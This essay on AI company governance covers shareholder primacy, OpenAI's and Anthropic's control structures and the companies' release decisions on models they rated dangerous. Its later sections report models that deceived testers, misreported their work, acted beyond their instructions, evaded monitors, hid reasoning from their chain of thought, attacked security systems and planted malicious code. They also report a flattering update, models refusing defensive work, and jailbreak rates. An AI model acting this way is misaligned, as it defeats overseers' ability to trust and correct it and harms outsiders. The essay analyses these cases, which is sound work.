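The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known moral defence of shareholder primacy in a 1970 essay for the New York Times, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive works for the owners and should make as much money for them as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected the executive to do so. Shareholders who care about a cause can give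 to it out of their dividends.

Politicians on both the left and the right have criticised this position. Bainbridge (2023) quotes the Republican Marco Rubio, who said that maximising shareholders' wealth puts wider harms "outside the realm of business decisions".

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that this always means making them richer. They point out that shareholders also care about other people. Friedman's advice to make money first and give it away later works only if a donation can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In one of their examples, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings may achieve more if Walmart stops selling high-capacity gun magazines than if she gives her dividend to a gun-control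 campaign. The argument is even stronger for an AI accident that no donation could repair.

Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on company policy. Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders, and a safer product would cost it $1 million but spare the public $20 million of harm. A shareholder who casts the deciding vote for the safer product gives up $1,000 and prevents $20 million of harm. She would vote that way even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only a thousandth of her own, because preventing the harm would still be worth $20,000 to her.

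The same shareholder might still sell to a buyer who planned to make the dangerous product. She knows that her decision probably won't affect whether his bid succeeds, so if he offers her $500 more than her shares are worth, she may as well take the money. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". It can lead a company to behave worse than most of its shareholders would have chosen.

Their proposal would help the public only as far as shareholders care about the public. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf and may not know what they want. Friedman's supporters can reply that elected governments should set the rules on dangerous products, though some dangers go unregulated when technology changes faster than the law.

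### Pressure without a legal duty

Directors who would win in court may still have strong reasons to put profit first. Many executives receive much of their pay in shares. If a chief executive holds shares worth $200 million and a safety delay cuts the price by 5 per cent, she loses $10 million. Share options can encourage risk even more, because their holder profits when the price rises but can lose no more than the options' value when it falls.

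Companies that need new capital must also satisfy the people who provide it. Tallarita, a legal scholar, wrote in 2024 that investors are unlikely to give AI companies the huge sums they need without asking for control rights. Weiss notes that start-ups have long let investors veto certain decisions, such as paying dividends, and that a recent change to Delaware law expressly allows contracts of this kind. A shareholder who cared about safety could use a similar veto to block a dangerous release, but would need enough bargaining power to get one.

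A low share price can attract a takeover. A buyer who thinks a careful company could earn more by moving faster can buy enough shares to replace the board. This threat is serious for a medium-sized listed company with many small shareholders, but much weaker for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars or one whose founder controls the votes.

Shareholders can also vote directors out without proving that they did anything wrong. How much this worries a director depends on who holds the votes. Henry Ford lost to the Dodge brothers in court in 1919, but he owned 58 per cent of the shares and still decided who sat on the board. He bought the brothers out later that year for $25 million.

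## Can a company's structure protect its mission from its investors?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to give control like Henry Ford's to people who would put a public mission first. They offered investors a share of the profits but let people with little or no financial interest in the company choose most or all of the directors. OpenAI's structure has faced two serious tests, first when its board dismissed the chief executive and later when investors refused to provide money on the old terms.

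### OpenAI's first structure

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. They promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors.

Donations could not pay for the computing power the directors wanted, so in 2019 they moved the staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes the warning that every investor received, which advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

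OpenAI also capped what investors could earn, at up to 100 times their investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that the cap for Microsoft, which eventually committed $13 billion, would have been $1.3 trillion. OpenAI would have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap limited Microsoft's returns. Until then, Microsoft had as much reason as an ordinary shareholder to want higher profits.

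### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed he was rushing products to market and telling them too little about it, though personal conflicts may also have contributed. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary, but it had no vote on the decision and heard about it only minutes beforehand.

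The four directors who dismissed Altman had the legal power to do so, but they reversed the decision after five days. Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pressed them to bring him back, but on 19 November the board appointed another interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. The next day about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, signed it too. On 22 November the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors agreed to step down.

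During the dispute, an OpenAI executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The nonprofit's legal purpose supported that answer. But closing OpenAI would have made AI safer only if the work had stopped or passed to more careful people. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work at a company with ordinary shareholders. The staff's threat to leave therefore weakened both the directors' bargaining position and their ethical case for holding out.

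### Amoral drift without shareholders

Hart and Zingales argued that a company can lose its ethical commitments, which they called *amoral drift*, when its shareholders sell to a less ethical buyer. They suggested that a founder can resist this by taking power away from shareholders, for example with special voting shares or a board like a charity's. OpenAI had a nonprofit board in control, but the board still failed when it tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023.

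*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the defeat by adding "superstakeholders" to the theory. These are employees and suppliers who own a large stake in a company's future profits and also provide something it can't do without. If they dislike a decision, they can bring the company to a halt, while an ordinary shareholder can only vote, sue or sell.

Many of OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake because they held shares. Thrive was arranging to buy some of these shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in 2023. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from such purchases and considered valuing their own holdings at zero. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and also supplied its computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut it off.

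Money may not have been the employees' main motive. Many may have trusted Altman or been angry that the directors explained so little, though the chapter's account of their motives is speculative. But whatever their reasons, the directors could not run OpenAI without them. Tallarita soon concluded from this that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of its executives as well as its investors, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

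### The settlement of October 2025

Prospective investors posed the next challenge to OpenAI's structure. In late 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business with no cap on profits. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, also made new funding depend on removing the cap. In December OpenAI announced a plan for the nonprofit to keep a large shareholding but lose control.

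The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had to approve the change. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The final settlement, in October 2025, had these main terms:

- The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 per cent of it, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent.
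- The Foundation appoints all the company's directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other votes can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

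Investors therefore won on profits, while the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports the Tufts University management professor's argument that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. That figure describes ownership. The nonprofit appoints every director, which gives it much more control than a 26 per cent shareholding normally would.

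A stronger objection, from Ebrahim, is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. The settlement only partly addresses this by requiring the safety committee's chair to come from outside the company's board. Ebrahim also noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, which he thinks will make it harder to hold either board accountable for safety.

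The Foundation also has a financial reason to want growth. OpenAI valued the Foundation's endowment at about $130 billion, so a 10 per cent fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation around $13 billion it could have spent on charitable work.

Musk asked a federal court in California to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused its leaders of stealing a charity, but he also owned a competitor, xAI. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal, but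 the judge suggested that would be difficult because the verdict rested on a question of fact. For now, the two attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can enforce the settlement.

### Anthropic's shares and its Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. On 26 October 2026 the company applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

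| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

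Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which is the company's stated public benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of those directors. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

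The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can decide. Class A holders together have only 49.9 per cent of the ordinary votes, however many shares the public buys, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders can therefore choose the directors whom the Trust doesn't elect and defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal.

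Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the filing in his newsletter, thezvi, writes that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees support them. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with less to gain personally have more influence. Before the filing, Fried and Reiter had described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of stockholders remove the Trust's power.

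TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, reassured worried investors and clients in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. He may be right, though partly because Anthropic's leaders and staff would have less need to resign en masse. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders and the employees could use their votes to fight the decision.

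Nobody outside the company has much power to make the Trust more cautious. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and groups of its larger, long-term stockholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous and profitable strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a leader in global health.

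The founders' special share will eventually expire. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone, the directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year. A hostile buyer would then need at least two elections to replace most of the board. The employees' special shares expire with the founders' share, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on.

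Anthropic tells investors that they may lose money for the sake of its mission. Its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", according to a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Investors who have read this will find it hard to claim later that the company misled them about its priorities. But the warning doesn't commit the founders to giving up profit for the mission.

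Anthropic also lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology and admits that it may be unable to get adequate insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats these risks as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising, since the purpose of a share prospectus is to inform investors. Chakravorti also complains that Anthropic's reports on its public benefit describe its efforts rather than the results.

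### Bills that arrive whatever shareholders want

AI companies reserve computing power years ahead, often under contracts that require them to pay even if they don't use it. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, found that Anthropic owed around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and could not cancel most of them. It had promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Tom's Hardware puts OpenAI's long-term infrastructure commitments at $1.15 trillion.

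An example shows why such contracts discourage caution. Suppose an AI company has sales of $60 billion a year and spends $45 billion on computing and $10 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $5 billion. It then delays a model because of a safety concern, and its sales fall by a fifth to $48 billion. If the company pays only for the computing it uses, that bill also falls by a fifth, to $36 billion, and it still makes $2 billion. If it must pay the full $45 billion, it loses $7 billion.

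The directors face that loss even if no shareholder can vote against them. The company can cover it from savings for a while, but after that it needs new investors or lenders, who can set conditions, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024.

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. If the $450 billion falls due evenly, Anthropic would owe between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Its reserve could cover two or three years of those payments without any revenue, leaving aside wages and other costs. A six-month delay to one model would not bankrupt the company. A long halt in its growth would be more serious, because commitments of $800 billion spread over ten years would cost $80 billion a year, while its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year.

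Google and Amazon are among the companies waiting for these payments, and they are also shareholders. Their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, but Anthropic depends on their data centres. That resembles Microsoft's position at OpenAI in 2023, though Anthropic has several suppliers and would be less vulnerable if one cut it off. Because Anthropic owes them so much, the suppliers also want it to survive, which gives them a reason to renegotiate if it gets into trouble.

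Lenders have no duty to consider the public benefit. While a company pays on time, they usually have little say in how it behaves. If it runs short of money, they can gain control, as MPower Financing's lenders did in 2025 even though MPower was a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so the rating agency sees a real but modest risk that Anthropic won't repay them.

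### Founders who answer to nobody

Founder control is common among technology companies, and most of them have no body like Anthropic's Trust. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the same way. All three can accept lower profits for ethical reasons without losing a shareholder vote.

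Founders with voting control can also reject ethical demands from shareholders. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Some investors wanted more caution, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to overrule them.

A founder with enough votes can usually abandon a public commitment. Elon Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, within months of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. OpenAI would find this harder, because the OpenAI Foundation can veto any change to the company's stated public benefit.

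Anthropic spreads founder control among seven people, which protects it against one founder changing their mind but not against a view that most of them share. The founders are also rich shareholders. Each held more than 240 million Class A shares in September 2026, some as options, though they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Their voting power won't shrink as they give those shares away, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. They may then care less about profit, but a bad decision will also lose them less money.

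### Guardians who answer to nobody

Most critics of these structures expect the mission's guardians to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also overreach. A company can pay its managers for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to reward someone for benefiting humanity. If nobody can replace the guardians either, nothing corrects them when they misjudge what the mission requires.

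Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company that gave guardians this kind of power over investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value during the long dispute that followed. The directors' decision harmed investors, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

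Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had fired him left, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left too. Two cases are a small sample, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

The two cases also suggest that the guardians had too little power to carry out their decisions. Unilever controlled the finances and operations of Ben & Jerry's, while OpenAI depended on its staff and Microsoft. Guardians with more control over the business might have achieved what they wanted, but that would have helped the public only if their judgement was good.

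Anthropic's removal mechanism limits the damage that bad guardians could do, but Fried and Reiter accept that it also makes good ones more likely to give in. They add that guardians at only one or two companies would bring little benefit, because rivals without them would take up the profitable work the guardians refused.

### Who has the last word?

If OpenAI's managers wanted to release a model that its own testers considered dangerous, the Foundation's safety committee could forbid it, and no shareholder vote could directly reverse that decision. At Anthropic, the Trust could elect directors who would forbid such a release, but the founders and employees could overrule the Trust. A release that most of the founders supported would therefore be hard to stop from inside the company.

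In the opposite case, the directors hold back a model that the managers and staff want to sell. Events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that employees will win if nearly all of them agree and another company is ready to hire them. Employees could use the same power to stop a release they thought was dangerous. But those who own shares have a financial reason to support growth, and employers who want to build AI faster are easier to find than those who want to build it more slowly.

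People who buy shares on the stock market have the least power over either decision. Investors have much more power before they invest, and they used it to get OpenAI's profit cap removed. Lenders and computing suppliers could become decisive if a company could no longer pay its bills. Anthropic has enough cash that, for now, its founders hold the most power. At OpenAI, the Foundation has the strongest legal rights, but it depends on staff who can leave and investors who can refuse to pay for the next data centre.

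Taking votes away from shareholders therefore removes only one way that profit can override ethical concerns. It also lets Anthropic's founders win any ordinary vote themselves, so they can't blame a shareholder vote if they put profit first.

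## Do companies release AI systems they have called dangerous?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to decide what to do with a system that worried their staff. These decisions are the most direct evidence of whether AI companies will sell systems they have called dangerous.

Both sides can find examples that suit them, so a fair count needs a rule. Under a strict one, a decision counts only if the company itself called the system dangerous before deciding whether to release it, either in a document or through a test against its own standards. Warnings from outsiders do not count. The company then has five options:

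- release the system *unchanged*;
- release it *with safeguards*, such as training it to refuse harmful requests;
- *restrict* it to selected users;
- *delay* the release;
- *withhold* the system for good.

Companies often combine these options.

| System | Company's own warning | Outcome | Delay | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Delayed, then released in full | Almost 9 months | Two graduates published a copy |
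| LaMDA and Bard (2021–23) | Impersonation, deception (doubtful case) | Restricted, then released with safeguards | 22 months | ChatGPT came out first |
| First Claude (2022) | None published at the time (doubtful case) | Delayed | About a year | ChatGPT came out first |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | "High" in biology | Released with safeguards | None announced | Anthropic had taken similar precautions |
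| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "High" in cyber | Released with safeguards | None announced | Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same week |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Finds and exploits serious software flaws | Restricted | No general release | OpenAI first used its top cyber rating in September |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers | Fable 5 public with safeguards, Mythos restricted | None announced | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer |
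| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Critical" in cyber | Released with safeguards, some abilities restricted | Up to 4 weeks | OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Deceptive, exceeded its instructions | Withheld | Successor came 7 weeks later | Anthropic and Google overtook GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | "Critical" in cyber, "High" in biology and AI self-improvement | Released with safeguards | None announced | Anthropic was days from its stock market debut |

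### Before companies had thresholds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into a plausible news article. OpenAI said it would not publish the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published a model of the same size, so withholding GPT-2 no longer kept such a model from the public.

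OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost little by waiting. Google had much more at stake with LaMDA, a conversational model it announced in May 2021. Google's researchers wrote in January 2022 that people might mistake such a system for a human, or use it to imitate how a particular person talks. For the rest of that year, Google let only small groups try it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than four months later, Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of its LaMDA language model, to the public in the United States and Britain. Google called Bard an experiment, put users on a waiting list and limited the length of conversations. The next month, Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. She said she had passed their concerns to senior leaders,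 who approved a limited launch.

If the reviewers wrote what Bloomberg's sources described, Bard is the clearest case of a company setting aside its caution because of a rival's launch. The case remains doubtful under the rule because Google never published the review, and the risks its researchers described in 2022 apply to any fluent chatbot.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company explained in March 2023 that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Waiting probably put Anthropic at a large commercial disadvantage, since it let OpenAI define the chatbot market. But Anthropic was worried about starting a race, which is different from thinking that Claude itself would hurt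 people. It also gave its reasons only afterwards.

### What a dangerous rating requires

Companies have since written *safety frameworks*, which are public rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. A framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. It requires the company to hold back a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches Critical, the company must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

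A dangerous rating therefore does not forbid a launch. It obliges OpenAI to add protections first, and OpenAI judges when they are good enough.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer of its own. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but chose to assume so. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added automated monitors to watch for biological topics. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 two months earlier on similar terms, because it could not rule out the same danger. OpenAI applied the High rating again in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. (A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.)

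In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for hacking. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, as its first High model in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI monitored how the model was used and gave vetted security professionals wider access than other customers.

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview two months later. It announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan a general release. Instead it let several dozen organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June. In the meantime, members of an online chat group had got into the model by guessing its web address and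 using a contractor's access.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged the model to be below the company's threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. In September, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) still described the Mythos release as restricted.

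Anthropic's safeguards did turn customers away. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the models refused, so Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model.

### The three Astra decisions

OpenAI's most consequential decisions came in the autumn of 2026. On 7 August the company announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests:

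- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and it paused some training. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one expert test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file.

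OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, two days later. Selected businesses got it first, and developers and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later. The public version will not write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw is real. OpenAI also added automated monitors that can stop the model mid-task, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as having a "significant compute cost".

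OpenAI had said that it delayed parts of the release for several weeks. It never announced an earlier launch date, so this warning can have delayed the release by at most 27 days, the time between the first warning and the launch. TechRadar wrote in its headline that OpenAI "releases it anyway" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). OpenAI did release the model, but the headline leaves out what the company removed from the public version.

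On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed tests of alignment, which is how well a system follows its users' intentions. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

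Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, but persistence can also lead it past the limits they set.

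Before OpenAI had a replacement ready, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than it on a general index of ability, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, and paying ChatGPT users got access the same day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's first day on the stock market, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It was also the first model OpenAI had sold with a High rating in AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and planned to give only a small, separately approved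 group a version that refuses fewer hacking requests.

### Two readings of "released with safeguards"

Someone who trusts the companies can argue that safeguards are the right way to act on ethical concerns. A model's danger depends on what people can get it to do, as well as on what it could do without restraints. If the public version of Astra reliably refuses to attack computers, OpenAI can sell it for spreadsheets and programming without helping criminals. On this view, withholding it would deprive millions of people of a useful product for very little extra safety.

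The safeguards also had drawbacks for OpenAI. It admitted that they would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and that fewer defenders would be able to use Astra against real attacks. It also disclosed facts that hurt its own case, which a company that cared only about the launch would have had little reason to publish. OpenAI's researchers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it.

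A sceptic can answer that OpenAI decides both what counts as dangerous and when the danger is small enough. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" sets no numerical limit. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. If a launch date is close, the leaders can accept whatever safeguards are ready and call them sufficient.

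OpenAI's figures on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, can support either reading. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the harmful requests in one set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the failure rate from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences that can block an answer or flag an account. Still, the calculation shows that the release depends heavily on those defences, which are harder for outsiders to assess.

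Sceptics also doubt that training has removed the underlying problem. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said in comments quoted by Transformer that such a sudden drop looks like "papering over specific problems".

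The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some support for Greenblatt's view when it simulated that summer's incidents. Astra tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project outside its task and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters for hacking requests, one of the model's main protections. At least in this setting, the results still conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-aligned model.

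GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI's standards can stop a launch. Just before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. However, a company interested only in profit might also have held it back, because an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and it harms customers first.

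Mythos Preview is a better test of whether a company cares about outsiders, because the likely victims of a hacking tool are people who never bought it. Anthropic sold the model to very few of the many customers who would have paid for it. The company also had selfish reasons to be careful, since a major attack using its model could have led to lawsuits and new regulation.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the sceptics' strongest case. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported on its own work. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also better at evading the monitors in some tests, and at first it resisted jailbreaks less well, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting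 these problems but does not expect its precautions to be enough "if it mattered most".

GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, and on most alignment tests it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. To settle this, outsiders would need to see both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI set before running them.

### What the count supports

The table contains eight decisions, excluding the doubtful cases of LaMDA and the first Claude and counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one decision. OpenAI released four models with safeguards, delayed one and withheld one. Anthropic restricted one model and divided its next release between the public and selected users. Neither company released a system immediately and unchanged after calling it dangerous.

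The companies therefore did not ignore their own warnings in these eight cases, but dangerous capabilities still tended to reach the market. Six of the eight decisions led to a public release of some kind. After each of the other two, the company was selling a newer model to the public within about two months. The warnings changed how companies released their technology, and sometimes when, but the delays lasted weeks or months.

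The count is not a success rate, because the list is incomplete. It leaves out GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI released both models with safeguards. Including them would bring the total for that outcome to six out of ten, but the list would still cover only two companies.

A company that never tests for danger, or never publishes the results, cannot appear in the count, so the rule exposes the more candid companies to criticism and spares the others. It also misses informal warnings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT although some expert testers had told it that the model's behaviour felt "off". The update flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote, in a post that CNBC's *AI research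 takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* quotes. The rule excludes this update because nobody had formally rated it dangerous, even though it is the nearest thing to a release "unchanged".

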